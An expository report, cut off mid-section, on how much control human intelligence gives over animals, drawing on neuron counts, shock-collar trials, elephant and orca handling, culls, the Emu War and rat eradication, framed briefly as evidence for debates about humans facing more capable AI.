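# How much control superior intelligence gives over another agent: the evidence from humans and animals

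## The question, and what counts as control

Humans are far better than other animals at planning, predicting and learning. For thousands of years, through hunting, farming, pest control, training and breeding, they have tried to make animals do what people want, or at least to stop them doing what people do not want. The animals have their own aims and share almost no language with people. The record of these attempts is the longest test there is of how much control an agent gains over another by being more intelligent.

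Whether gorillas survive as a species depends on what humans decide, and very little on what gorillas do. Yet a genius can fail to get a cat into a carrier, as the programmer Maciej Cegłowski pointed out in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). These two observations seem to conflict. In arguments about how people would fare against AI more capable than they are, the gorillas are used as a warning and the cat as a reassurance.

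The gorilla and cat examples conflict less than they seem to, because the humans in them want different things. People who clear a forest or hunt in it do not need a gorilla's cooperation. Cegłowski's genius needs the cat to cooperate, or else has to wrestle it into the carrier, which Cegłowski counts as brute force rather than intelligence. So before asking how much control intelligence gives, we have to define "control" and "intelligence", and both are hard to define.

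### Why intelligence has no single scale

In this report, a cognitive advantage means being better than another agent at modelling, predicting, planning and learning. The definition deliberately leaves out success. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, summarised a meeting of neuroscientists who study species from flies to humans. They reported no agreed definition of intelligence and, for coherence, adopted a common one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". That definition partly settles the question of control in advance. An agent that gets its way with others more often counts as more intelligent for that very reason, so it is hard to see what would show intelligence failing to bring control.

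Intelligence in the narrower sense is also hard to measure. In a review of a book on AI, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that there is "no useful measure or even definition of intelligence across animals" (*Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, 2014). Researchers have since done many neuron counts, but his criticism still seems fair.

Brain size is the obvious measure of intelligence, but it ranks elephants well above the people who keep them. Anatomists therefore tried dividing an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. Humans score highest on this ratio, at 7 to 8, but some of the other rankings are strange. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) notes that the African elephant scores 1.3, about the same as a walrus, a camel or a squirrel. Capuchin monkeys score above the great apes, even though great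 apes behave more flexibly.

Herculano-Houzel and her co-workers prefer to count neurons. They dissolve brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, stain the nuclei that belong to neurons, and count samples of the liquid. The elephant turned out to have three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them sit in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. In the cerebral cortex, the outer part that mammals rely on for much of their flexible behaviour, it has about a third of the human number. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, used the method on carnivores, and Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used it on a whale. Together the three studies give these figures:

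| Species | Brain mass | Neurons, whole brain | Neurons, cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | 34 g | 2.1 billion | 0.44 billion |
| Cat | 35 g | 1.2 billion | 0.25 billion |
| Dog | 86 g | 2.3 billion | 0.53 billion |
| Lion | 199 g | 4.7 billion | 0.55 billion |
| Brown bear | 315 g | 9.6 billion | 0.25 billion |
| Human | about 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57.5 billion | 3.2 billion |
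| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The animals rank differently from column to column. A bear's brain is nine times the size of a cat's but has the same number of cortical neurons. The carnivore figures come from one or two animals per species, so the small difference between dog and lion, which also goes against the paper's title, is not meaningful.

Even humans' first place in the last column depends on the counting method. An older method, which samples slices of tissue under a microscope, had given the minke whale 12.8 billion cortical neurons, four times the new figure. The same method gave the long-finned pilot whale twice the human number, according to *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think the older studies sampled too little tissue. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts,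 and other issues*, accept that the new count may be right and have withdrawn an argument based on the old one. They still consider neuron counts too noisy to predict behaviour, and point out that body size alone accounts for roughly 80% of the variation in these counts across mammals.

Researchers can also test what animals can do instead of measuring their brains. The best-known attempt is the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which has ten tasks about the physical world (such as finding hidden food, judging quantities and using a tool) and six about other minds (such as following a gaze, reading a gesture and copying a solution). Children of two and a half do about as well as chimpanzees on the physical tasks and better on the social ones. In *The lemur baseline*, Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) gave the battery to three species of lemur, including the grey mouse lemur, whose brain has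 a volume of 1.6 cubic centimetres, compared with 368 for a chimpanzee's. The lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks but matched them on the social ones. That match is weaker than it sounds, because the species comparison left out the social-learning task, which no lemur solved. It also left out the tool-use task, which only one lemur solved.

Ravens do better still. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), Pika, Sima and colleagues adapted the battery for eight hand-raised birds and found that they performed very similarly to adult great apes on every group of tasks except the spatial one. The birds took part only when they chose to, and the researchers had to stop testing one that gave up during the second round. A poor score in this kind of work can mean that an animal cannot do the task or that it does not care to.

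Single tests do not settle which animals are smarter either. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes a study of 567 animals from 36 species. Absolute brain volume best predicted success at tasks such as reaching around a transparent cylinder for food instead of bumping into it. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, then gave the cylinder task to great tits, which have about a thousandth of a chimpanzee's brain volume. The tits passed 80% of the time, nearly as often as crows and apes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* notes that researchers in the field tend to avoid asking which animals are smarter and ask instead how well each copes with its own surroundings.

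People can still plan better than dogs, but nobody can plot control against intelligence and read off how much more control an extra unit of intelligence would give. The animal record allows a cruder exercise, which is to take a gap in intelligence that is very large by any sensible measure and look at how much control it has given people. Part of that gap is knowledge that people inherit from earlier generations.

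### Five degrees of control

Control means making another agent's behaviour or fate follow one's own aims when its motives differ from them. A dog that eats its dinner is doing what its owner wants, but this does not show that the owner controls it, because the dog would have eaten the food for anybody.

Control comes in degrees, which can be illustrated with a dog. The crudest is removal, which means killing the dog or driving it away. Confinement keeps the dog in one place with a kennel, a fence or a leash. Prevention stops one particular act and otherwise leaves the dog free, as a muzzle stops biting. Direction means getting the dog to do something, such as sit, come when its owner calls, or drive sheep through a gate. Reliability means the dog behaves as wanted even when nobody is supervising it. For example, it does not take the roast from the table when the family is out of the room.

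These kinds of control require different knowledge. Removing a dog mainly requires knowing where it is. Confining it requires knowing how high it jumps and whether it digs. Directing it requires some idea of what it wants badly enough to work for, or fears badly enough to avoid. Making it reliable requires knowing what it will want later, in a situation where its owner won't be present.

Success at one degree of control does not carry over to the next. A good fence may confine a dog without stopping it from barking all night, and a muzzle that prevents biting will not bring the dog back from the far side of a park. A dog that sits for a biscuit may still empty the biscuit tin when nobody is in the kitchen, and an owner who has only seen it sit will probably misjudge that risk. The harder degrees also don't always include the easier ones. Someone who feeds a street dog can often call it over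 every evening but never get a collar on it.

Humans largely control the fate of Cegłowski's cat. It probably lives in its owner's house and eats what its owner buys, and there is a fair chance that a vet has neutered it. But the owner can't direct the cat on the morning of its vet appointment.

A claim that humans control some animal therefore needs to state how much control they have, and usually over how many animals and for how long. Keeping one dog in a yard for an afternoon and keeping every dog in a city off the streets for a year are both confinement, but success at the first is little evidence that people can do the second.

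### Unable, unwilling or not allowed

When people fail to control an animal, they may have been unable to, they may have decided it wasn't worth the effort or money, or they may have held back because it was illegal or they thought it was wrong. These cases look the same from outside because the animal carries on as before.

India's street dogs are a current example. In 2026 the country's Supreme Court issued directions to relocate stray dogs from public spaces. *Animal rights groups' protest on June 13 against SC order* (The Pioneer, 2026) reported that activists in Delhi objected that the directions could weaken protection against cruelty, and blamed the state of the streets on years of poor sterilisation and vaccination by city authorities. In September, In Defense of Animals' *A Turning Point for India's Street Dogs?* reported that the court had ordered oversight of the sterilisation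 programmes but still barred some of the removed dogs from returning. By October, the Delhi High Court said the public was suffering because the authorities were apparently not taking care to carry out the directions strictly (Thapliyal, *Public Suffering Due To Authorities' Failure To Implement SC Directions*, 2026).

Dogs remain on the streets of Indian cities partly for reasons of conscience and partly because officials have done too little to remove them. The activists have their own reasons for blaming the authorities, but a court with the opposite complaint blames them too. Neither describes the dogs as outwitting the dog-catchers. We can't tell from this dispute whether an Indian city could clear its streets of dogs if it tried as hard as it could.

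Mixing up the reasons can make human control look weaker or stronger than it is. If we count every surviving street dog as a human failure, we underestimate human power, because people leave many things undone without ever having seriously tried to do them. But if we excuse every failure by saying that people weren't really trying, no failure can ever show a limit to their control. A man who chases his own loose dog around a field for an hour, for example, is trying to catch it and failing. The informative cases are those in which somebody had the motive, the money and the permission, and still failed.

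Cost is the hardest of the three to handle. Almost anything is possible if people spend enough, and greater intelligence should help them find cheaper methods. If people know of no method of controlling an animal that is worth paying for, this is some evidence about the limits of their intelligence as well as about their priorities. It is weaker evidence than the failure of an all-out attempt, and it should be reported with the cost of the available methods.

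### What a controller has to work with

People can control an existing animal in three broad ways: coercion, environment design and incentives. (Breeding is separate because it alters the animal's descendants.) Coercion changes behaviour by physical force, pain or the threat of either, as when an owner drags a dog off the sofa. Environment design arranges the surroundings so that the animal's own motives and senses lead it to the wanted outcome. For example, the owner could put a softer bed next to the radiator. An incentive is a reward that depends on the wanted behaviour, such as a biscuit for getting down. Most owners combine these methods.

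All of these work on people too, but people have many other ways to get what they want from one another. This is partly because of differences in motives. An employer can offer a stranger money without knowing his tastes, because the stranger can spend it on whatever he likes. A dog doesn't care about money, its reputation or a criminal record, so the controller has to find out what that particular dog does care about. The controller's own preferences are a poor guide, since dogs will happily do things most people find disgusting, such as rolling in a dead animal.

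Language accounts for much of the rest, though animals can pick up some human signals without it. In the study by Fichtel and colleagues, lemurs that had to use a person's cues to choose between two hiding places found the food in 65 to 71% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. A person can use such cues to show an animal where something is, but not to give reasons, refer to next week, or explain what will happen otherwise.

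So the controller cannot explain anything to the animal. A doctor can get a patient to hold still for a needle by telling him what it is for, but a dog has to be held down or trained beforehand. Nor can the controller promise a dog a long walk on Sunday in return for good behaviour on Thursday. Threats are also much more limited. A law can deter people who have never been to court, while a dog generally has to find out what a raised hand does before it learns to fear one, and the hand has to be in sight.

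The controller also cannot ask an animal why it refuses or what would change its mind. If a dog refuses to climb the stairs, its owner has to try one thing after another and watch to find out whether its leg hurts, whether something on the landing frightened it, or what it would accept in return for going up. A wrong guess may leave the dog warier of the stairs.

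## Force and punishment applied to one animal

Physical restraint is the simplest form of coercion. An owner can pick up and carry a dog that refuses the stairs without understanding why it refuses. The dog doesn't have to learn anything for this to work, but the control lasts only as long as the owner holds on.

A person's strength limits how far they can control an animal by force. *Review of Collars, Harnesses, and Head Collars for Walking Dogs* (2025) describes an experiment in which 28 dogs walked a circuit past food, a thrown toy and an unfamiliar dog, once in a flat collar and once in a padded harness. Small dogs pulled with a peak force of 122% of their own weight, and medium and large dogs with about 85%. Most adults can hold a dog that pulls this hard on a lead. The dogs pulled harder in the harness, and the experimenters suggested that pressure hurts less on the chest than on the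 neck. If so, an ordinary collar reduces pulling partly by causing discomfort.

Handlers can also deliberately tie discomfort to an act. Blackwell, Bolster and colleagues (2012), in *The use of electronic collars for training domestic dogs*, give the standard terms. Positive punishment makes an act less frequent by following it with something unpleasant ("positive" because the handler adds something). Negative reinforcement makes an act more frequent because the act ends or avoids something unpleasant. A jerk on the lead when a dog lunges at a cyclist is positive punishment if the dog then lunges less often. Steady pressure that stops when the dog walks to heel is negative reinforcement.

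Coercion requires much less punishment once the animal learns avoidance, which means changing its behaviour before any pain arrives. *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods* (Johnson and Wynne, 2024) describes a 1953 study in which the psychologists Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne put dogs in a box with an electrified floor. A light went out, and then the floor delivered a strong shock. The dogs cried out, urinated and salivated, and learned to escape by jumping over a barrier into another part of the box. Later they jumped as soon as the light went out, before the shock. A dog that jumps in time avoids the pain but never finds out whether the floor is still electrified.

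Whether punishment achieves this much depends on what the animal can connect with the pain. Suppose a dog eats a roast, and its owner comes home two hours later, finds out and hits it. The dog has just run to the door to greet him, and he cannot explain that the blow is for the roast. The dog may well learn to be wary when he comes home and still eat roasts when it can.

Johnson and Wynne also describe a 2007 experiment in which Schalke and colleagues gave laboratory beagles shocks at the collar's highest setting. Some beagles were shocked for moving towards a mock prey animal, others for going after it despite hearing the command "here", and the rest at arbitrary moments while the prey was present. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose most in the beagles shocked at arbitrary moments and least in those shocked for moving towards the prey. Because the setting was the same for all the dogs, the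 difference seems to have depended on whether a dog could tell what caused the pain and how to prevent it.

### When a threat is enough

A threat should deter an animal when the punishment it expects outweighs what the act is worth to it:

p × S > G

Here p is the chance of punishment that the animal has come to expect, S is the severity of the punishment, and G is the gain from the act, measured on the same scale as S. Suppose a dog gains 10 from chasing a rabbit and loses 15 from a shock. If it expects a shock in nine chases out of ten, its expected loss is 13.5 and it should stay put. If it expects a shock in only half its chases because the handler is inattentive, the expected loss falls to 7.5 and it should chase. The expected loss equals the gain when p is G/S, which here means a shock in two chases out of three.

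Careless handlers also hurt animals that have done nothing wrong, which reduces the benefit of behaving well. If q is the chance of punishment for an animal that complies, the condition becomes (p − q) × S > G. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.4, the left side is again only 7.5, so the dog chases. If punishment is random, p equals q and no severity deters the animal. Timing, consistency and a visible way to comply matter so much because each widens the gap, in the animal's experience, between what happens when it offends and when it doesn't.

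Dogs do not do this arithmetic, so the condition only roughly predicts what they will learn from repeated outcomes. Because a dog has to learn p from its own experience, a handler needs to catch nearly all early offences.

The condition fails in two common situations: when the handler is absent and when the dog has a strong motive. If the dog has noticed that punishment comes only when a person is there, p drops to zero when the person leaves, and a harsher punishment makes no difference. If the chase is worth 40 to the dog, a shock with a severity of 15 will fail even when it is certain. The handler can use a stronger shock, but animals can get used to shocks that increase gradually, and a handler who starts high causes more pain with every mistake.

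### Trials of electric collars

An electric collar lets a handler shock a dog from across a field the moment it misbehaves. This should make the collar a good test of punishment, because it removes much of the difficulty of timing and distance. But the main trials reached opposite conclusions.

*The Welfare Consequences and Efficacy of Training Pet Dogs* (Cooper, Cracknell and colleagues, 2014) first reports observations of nine dogs in ordinary training with shock collars, eight of them because they chased sheep. The sheep chasers' trainers used settings at or near the collar's maximum and gave no warning signal. Six of the eight dogs approached the sheep only once or twice, received one shock each time, and then stopped. Another received five shocks. None of the nine dogs yelped before its first shock, but the observers counted 13 yelps afterwards, and the share of time the dogs spent tense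 rose from 10% to 50%.

The main trial had 63 dogs, 51 of them brought in for chasing animals, people or cars. Two trainers nominated by collar manufacturers trained 21 dogs with collars and 21 without. Two trainers from an association that rejects the collars trained the other 21, mainly with rewards. The dogs had two 15-minute sessions a day for up to five days. This time the collar trainers first found out how sensitive each dog was, and used a vibration to warn it before a shock. China, Mills and Cooper (2020) later used videos of these dogs to time their responses to "come" and "sit" for *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*. In the table, the owners' answers come from Cooper and colleagues and the rest from China and colleagues.

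| Measure | Collar | Same trainers, no collar | Reward trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who saw the original problem improve | 90.5% | 94.7% | 90.5% |
| Owners confident of continuing the training | 76.2% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Obedience to "come" at the first command | 71.0% | 72.4% | 82.5% |
| Obedience to "sit" at the first command | 76.8% | 72.7% | 83.5% |
| Average delay in responding to "come" | 1.35 s | 1.24 s | 1.13 s |

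These trainers did little or no better with the collar than without it. The reward trainers did better, though not necessarily because of the rewards. They were different people working at a different site and in a milder season, and they gave simpler signals. China and colleagues concluded that collars are unnecessary for teaching a dog to come when called.

That conclusion is reasonable for what they measured, which was whether a trainer can direct a dog at close range. The dogs were mostly on ten-metre leads and spent about 70% of the time within a metre of the trainer, and the sheep were in pens. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a shock will stop a loose dog in the middle of a chase.

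In a commentary on the paper, Sargisson and McLean (2021) objected that the trainers had not used the collars in the most effective way. They argued that stopping predatory behaviour requires intense shocks as a direct punishment. In *Response*, Cooper, Mills and China (2021) accepted that such shocks had deterred dogs under controlled conditions, but doubted that ordinary owners could time them well in a real field. Bad timing makes a strong shock crueller and less useful.

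Johnson and Wynne then tested strong punishment. They recruited 30 dogs in Florida, kept the 19 that reliably chased a lure, a strip of plastic that raced around a course, and randomly assigned them to training with a shock collar or with food. When a collar dog reached the lure, the trainer said "banana" and gave it a shock, starting at level 6 out of 10. The food dogs first spent 20 minutes hearing "banana" just before a treat dropped into a bowl. Then they heard the word when they were about halfway to the lure, and could have a treat if they came back to the start. Some food dogs started with the lure at full speed and others with it standing still.

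All six collar dogs in the analysis stopped chasing within two sessions. None of them chased in any of the three tests in the training field, and four of the six also passed in a new field with a soft toy as the lure. (The paper's abstract says that 67% chased the toy, which contradicts its results section.) None of the 11 food dogs passed any test. The researchers had removed two other collar dogs because they received more than the 20 shocks the ethics committee allowed, so at least some dogs would endure a lot of pain to chase. The dogs that stopped spent more time staring at the lure, which suggests they still wanted it.

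In one test, the owner and trainer left the dog alone in the field. All six collar dogs still refrained from chasing, which seems to contradict the idea that punishment stops working when the handler leaves. They probably refrained because the shock had come when they touched the lure, with the people some 45 metres away. This may have taught them that the lure hurts, whereas a slapped dog learns to associate the pain with the hand. The test is limited because the dogs were still wearing their collars, in the field where they had received the shocks, one day after training ended.

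Some longer-term evidence comes from New Zealand, where dogs must have aversion training before they enter kiwi habitat. Trainers shock the dogs for touching stuffed or frozen kiwis. Johnson and Wynne report that 89% of nearly 1,200 dogs needed only one shock in their first session. Researchers tested 55 dogs a year after training, and 12.7% showed interest in the birds. The aversion had weakened after three years. Cooper and colleagues note in their reply that these studies did not show that the training protects live kiwis.

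Critics of the Florida trial mostly attack its food training. Bastos, Warren and Krupenye (2024), in *What evidence can validate a dog training method?*, questioned whether the protocols were suitable and rejected the claim that the collars did little harm. A preprint, *A Critical Evaluation of Johnson and Wynne's (2024) Methodology*, argues that the trainers misapplied the reward method. DeLeeuw and Williams (2026), in *Professional dog trainers' perspectives on training methods*, call it the only published randomised trial on the question. They list as limitations its small sample, the collar dogs' extra session with the lure, and the failure to check whether food was the best reward for these dogs. Illis' *A critique of the "banana" shock collar study*, a blog post revised in November 2026 by a writer who wants the collars banned, adds that nobody had taught the dogs to run back to a person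 before expecting them to do it mid-chase. It also notes that both trainers use shock collars in their own work.

These objections are fair, and Johnson and Wynne conceded in their paper that slower food training might have worked. The objections leave open how a collar compares with good reward training, but they do not undermine the finding that strong shocks stopped the chasing. That finding also fits what happened to the sheep chasers in the 2014 preliminary study. The results are more consistent than the researchers' disagreement suggests. Strong shocks can prevent an act quickly, but nobody has shown that they are better than rewards at getting a dog to do something. DeLeeuw and Williams recommend that researchers on opposing sides design the next studies together.

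### Animals too strong to hold

A trainer whose collar fails can still put the dog on a lead, but a grown elephant weighs several tonnes, and no handler can hold one by hand. Handlers also have to start again with each animal, because people have never domesticated elephants.

Elephant trainers in parts of South and Southeast Asia traditionally start while the animal is small. They take a calf from its mother and tie it inside a narrow log pen, often called a crush. For days they allow it little food or sleep, strike or jab it when it fights the ropes, and ease off when it gives in. Later a driver, or mahout, rides on its neck and steers with his feet, his voice and a hooked metal goad that he presses into sensitive skin. He keeps the elephant chained when he is away.

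The adult elephant could kill the mahout at almost any time. It probably obeys in part because of expectations it formed as a calf, when people could overpower it. In terms of the deterrence condition, the elephant overestimates p and S. It rarely tests these estimates, so, like the dog that jumps when the light goes out, it never learns how much of the threat is still real.

A strong enough motive can override that expectation. Adult males go through musth, a period of weeks or months in which testosterone surges and they become far more aggressive. Mahouts generally chain up a bull in musth, keep out of reach and wait, rather than try to punish him out of it. Females also kill people. In Honolulu in August 1994, a circus elephant called Tyke killed her trainer, Allen Campbell, in front of an audience and escaped into the streets, where police shot her dead. We can't calculate a rate from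 a list of such deaths without knowing how many hours people spend within reach of elephants. But many American zoos have decided that the risk is too high, and their keepers now work with elephants through a barrier.

In ancient battles, an elephant's fear of its driver competed with the fear and pain the enemy caused. Plutarch writes in his Life of Marcellus that a Roman officer struck Hannibal's leading elephant with the spike of a standard. The elephant turned and ran into the one behind it, which threw the attack into confusion. Plutarch reports that more than 8,000 Carthaginians died in the battle, and he blames their own killed and wounded elephants for the worst of the slaughter.

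Hannibal's brother Hasdrubal prepared for the possibility that his elephants would run wild among his own troops. According to Mommsen's *The History of Rome*, he placed ten elephants in front of his right wing at the river Metaurus in northern Italy in 207 BC. Their drivers carried a mallet and a chisel. Livy writes in his own *The History of Rome* that when an elephant ran wild, the driver set the chisel where the head joins the neck and hammered it in. He adds that the drivers killed more of the elephants that day than the enemy did. Livy wrote nearly two centuries later, so the count deserves some caution, but the tools are plausible. They let the drivers kill an elephant they could no longer direct, but did not make the elephants more obedient.

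SeaWorld had no such device for Tilikum, a 12,000-pound orca at its park in Orlando. His case shows what force could do once training had failed. It is not a failure of punishment, because the company trained its whales mainly with rewards. Casebriefs' *Seaworld Of Florida, LLC v. Perez* recounts that during a show on 24 February 2010, Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into the pool and would not release her. She died of drowning and traumatic injuries.

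SeaWorld knew that Tilikum was dangerous and in what way, but it could not predict the day he would attack. He was one of three whales involved in a trainer's death in British Columbia in 1991, and EHS Today's *Federal Court Upholds OSHA Willful Citation Against SeaWorld for Trainer's Death* reports that SeaWorld had special protocols for him. Many of its other orcas had records of biting trainers, lunging at them or pulling them into the water, according to Quimbee's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez*.

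SeaWorld argued in court that its safety measures meant working with orcas was not a recognised hazard. A federal appeals court rejected this argument by two votes to one in 2014. Judge Judith Rogers wrote that the measures were "inadequate to eliminate or materially reduce the hazard" (Insurance Journal, 2014). The court upheld a requirement that trainers stay behind barriers or keep their distance during shows, which protects people without assuming that anyone can make an orca safe.

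### Supervision and risk

People can use force to remove or confine almost any animal they can catch. SeaWorld's trainers failed to prevent the orca Tilikum from killing one of them, but the company kept him in its pools until he died in 2017. Punishment works well to prevent an act in dogs when the act is easy to recognise and the handler can punish it at once. People can also use force to direct an animal, as mahouts do when they get elephants to haul logs and carry riders, but this can require a person to work with one animal for years.

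A handler's mistakes can also make the animal harder to handle later. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* (2026), a review of experiments on dogs' expectations, describes a comparison of 92 dogs from different training schools. Dogs from the schools that relied on aversive methods showed more signs of stress and higher cortisol after training, and in tests with ambiguous cues they behaved as if they expected worse outcomes. The researchers did not assign dogs to schools, so nervous or difficult dogs may have ended up in the harsher ones. Still, a dog that expects bad outcomes is likely to be harder to read and to teach.

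Of the degrees of control, coercion achieves reliability least often. The best evidence of reliability comes from the collar dogs, which left the lure alone when nobody was beside them, but this was a single act over a short period. Large animals need to be much more reliable. If an elephant refuses one in 10,000 commands and its driver gives 200 a day, it will refuse about once every 50 days. Most refusals will be harmless, but the driver can't tell in advance which one will be an attack, so he needs the chain or the barrier every day.

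## Force applied to a population: hunts, culls and eradication

When a whole population causes trouble, rather than one animal, people usually try to remove the animals, which doesn't depend on their cooperation. But killing part of a population changes the rest. The survivors have more food and may breed faster, some learn to avoid the hunters, and over generations the descendants of the animals that were hardest to kill can come to make up most of the population.

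### What eradication requires

Eradication means permanently removing every wild member of a species from an area, in a campaign with an end date. In *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, Bomford and O'Brien (2020) set out conditions they first published in 1995, three of which are essential. The campaign must remove animals faster than the population replaces them, at every density. No animals must be able to enter from outside the area. Every animal that can breed must be at risk from at least one of the methods in use.

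Whether a campaign is worth starting also depends on whether people can detect the last few animals, what it costs compared with permanent control, and whether the public will accept it. When the US Navy tried to shoot the goats on California's San Clemente Island from helicopters, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. The navy had to use nonlethal methods instead, which did not work.

It is hard to kill animals faster than they breed. Bomford and O'Brien cite estimates that feral goats can increase by 75% a year after a cull, and feral pigs by 86%. At 75%, hunters have to kill 43% of the goats every year just to keep the population level. If a campaign kills 99% of 100,000 goats and then stops, the remaining 1,000 could grow back to 100,000 in just over eight years.

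The last few animals cost the most to kill because they take the longest to find. Suppose a hunter's daily kill is proportional to the number of goats left, and he kills ten a day when there are 1,000. He would kill one a day when there are 100, and would need about 100 days to find the last goat. The first 900 goats would take about 230 days of hunting, the next 90 about another 230, and the last ten about 290.

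Real goats are harder to eradicate because they learn. On Raoul Island in New Zealand, which covers less than 3,000 hectares, the campaign took 12 years. The last goat took 1,000 hunter-days, and the last five cost $10,000 each. Bomford and O'Brien report that the survivors of each annual cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs. The vegetation also grew back, which made the goats harder to hunt and gave them enough food to double their birth rate.

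Hunters who find nothing can't be sure that no animals are left. Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* explains that managers often wait until any survivors have bred enough to become obvious, and then start again. Suppose managers think there is an even chance that one animal survives, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. After three empty searches, there is still a one in nine chance that it survives.

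Continents are much harder to clear of a species than islands, mainly because more animals arrive from outside. British trappers eradicated an isolated population of fewer than 5,000 muskrats in Scotland, while campaigns against the widespread muskrats of continental Europe failed. California once counted 27 successful eradications of insect pests, but 15 were of the same fruit fly. Bomford and O'Brien knew of no continent from which people had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate. The Department of Conservation's *Quantitative decision support for eradication* reports that new methods have since allowed New Zealand and other countries to clear larger islands and some mainland areas.

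### The Emu War

In late 1932, about 20,000 emus walked into the new wheat farms around Campion in Western Australia. They ate and trampled the crop, and left gaps in the fences that let rabbits in. Many of the farmers were First World War veterans who had seen what machine guns could do, and they asked the defence minister, Sir George Pearce, to send some. He sent Major Gwynydd Meredith of the artillery with two soldiers, two Lewis guns and 10,000 rounds.

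The first emus the soldiers met, on 2 November, were out of range and split into small groups when settlers tried to drive them into an ambush. Two days later the gunners hid near a dam and waited until more than 1,000 birds were close, but the gun jammed after killing 12. Meredith also mounted a gun on a truck, but the truck couldn't catch the emus and the ride was too rough for the gunner to shoot. By 8 November the soldiers had fired 2,500 rounds, and estimates of the dead ranged from 50 to 500. Pearce withdrew the guns that day, after critical press reports and a discussion in the federal parliament.

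The emus kept coming, the farmers complained, and the soldiers went back on 13 November. By early December they were killing about 100 birds a week. The army recalled Meredith on 10 December. He reported 986 kills from 9,860 rounds, a suspiciously neat ten rounds per bird. Even if that count is right, 986 was about 5% of the emus. Meredith also claimed that another 2,500 had died of their wounds. Popular Science's *Emus once faced down the Australian army—and won* quotes the historian Murray Johnson, who objected that nobody could have known how many birds were wounded. Johnson thought the guns had probably increased the crop losses, because the fleeing emus trampled the wheat.

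The Emu War is weaker evidence of human helplessness than its fame suggests. The government sent three men for a few weeks, and gave up when the results were poor and the press was mocking the campaign. Machine guns work best against a crowd, and frightened emus scatter, so the birds could escape without outthinking the men.

Bounty hunters, who were paid per dead bird, killed far more emus than the army did. In September 1935, *Emus Invade Farm Lands* (The Press, 1935) reported that one district had paid for more than 4,000 heads and that people were again asking for machine guns. *The Management of the Emu Dromaius novaehollandiae in Western Australia* (Riggert, 1975) appears to attribute 57,034 dead emus to the invasion that began in 1935, although popular accounts usually date this total to 1934.

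But hunters can kill many birds without reducing the population. *Bounty systems in vermin control* (Whitehouse, 1976) found that the number of emu bounties paid in Western Australia each year stayed almost constant for nearly 30 years. If hunters had been reducing the population, they should eventually have handed in fewer emus. Fox bounties rose over the same period from about 2,000 a year to 45,000.

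One explanation is that hunters mostly kill animals that would have died anyway. Half of the dingoes caught in Western Australia were less than a year old, the age when hunger and disease also kill the most. If 60 of every 100 pups would normally die, and hunters shoot 20 of those 60, the other 40 still grow up.

The payments also gave people an incentive to cheat. In 1969, South Australia tripled its dingo bounty to $6 while its neighbours still paid $2. Hunters handed in 19,490 scalps, up from about 3,000 the year before, and Whitehouse could not tell how many had come from across the border. In Michigan, people made fake woodchuck scalps by sewing ears onto scraps of fur. Even an honest hunter earns more where animals are plentiful than where they are doing damage, and has a reason to leave some alive for next year. Bounties seem to have worked only in unusual places, such as around the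 town of Cue, where dingoes were already rare and sheep farmers offered a large sum for each one that appeared.

Western Australia eventually relied on fences, which did not require anyone to find or kill the emus. In 1976 the state's barrier fences stopped an estimated 50,000 emus at the edge of the wheat country, according to Sexton (1976), in *Emus on the move*. The state conservation department (DBCA) notes in *Emu* that the birds sometimes break through. But tens of thousands of emus have starved at the fences or been shot or poisoned there, according to Bradby, Fitzsimons and colleagues (2014), in *Ecological connectivity or Barrier Fence?*

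### One rat

In 2004, James Russell, then a doctoral student at the University of Auckland, used an uninhabited New Zealand island to test how hard it is to catch a single rat that lands on an island with no other rats. He and his colleagues published the result in *Nature* in 2005.

Researchers caught an adult male Norway rat on one island in a trap baited with chocolate, the Mail & Guardian reported. They took a DNA sample from its tail, fitted it with a radio collar and released it on a different island, Motuhoropapa, which covers about ten hectares. They tracked the rat with the collar for the first four weeks, then tried to catch it.

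According to the *Supplementary Methods* to the *Nature* paper, the researchers put traps baited with peanut butter near the rat's den, then a circle of five more baited with salmon and salami. They handled the traps through plastic to avoid leaving a human scent and placed sticks to stop the rat getting in from behind. In January 2005 they brought in trained rodent-detection dogs. The rat meanwhile swam some 400 metres of open sea to the next island, Otata, and the dogs followed in March. The rat died in a trap there 18 weeks after its release, according to Scoop's *Rodent Gives Conservationists Slip for Four Months*.

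This was one rat, and it may have been unusually wary because it had already been trapped once. But the people hunting it knew which island it had started on, what it weighed and, for a month, exactly where it slept. Even with this information, they struggled to get it to touch a trap when it had a whole island's food to itself.

A larger number of rats had been much easier to remove from a similar island. Hawea Island in Fiordland covers nine hectares and had 50 to 100 Norway rats. *Eradication of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus) from Hawea Island, Fiordland, using brodifacoum* reports that a poisoning campaign killed all of them in about two weeks. The planners considered the rats' behaviour and how the poison worked, and kept checking for survivors during the campaign. Good planning gave people complete control over the fate of these rats, but they had to do that planning before the poisoning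 began.

### Clearing islands

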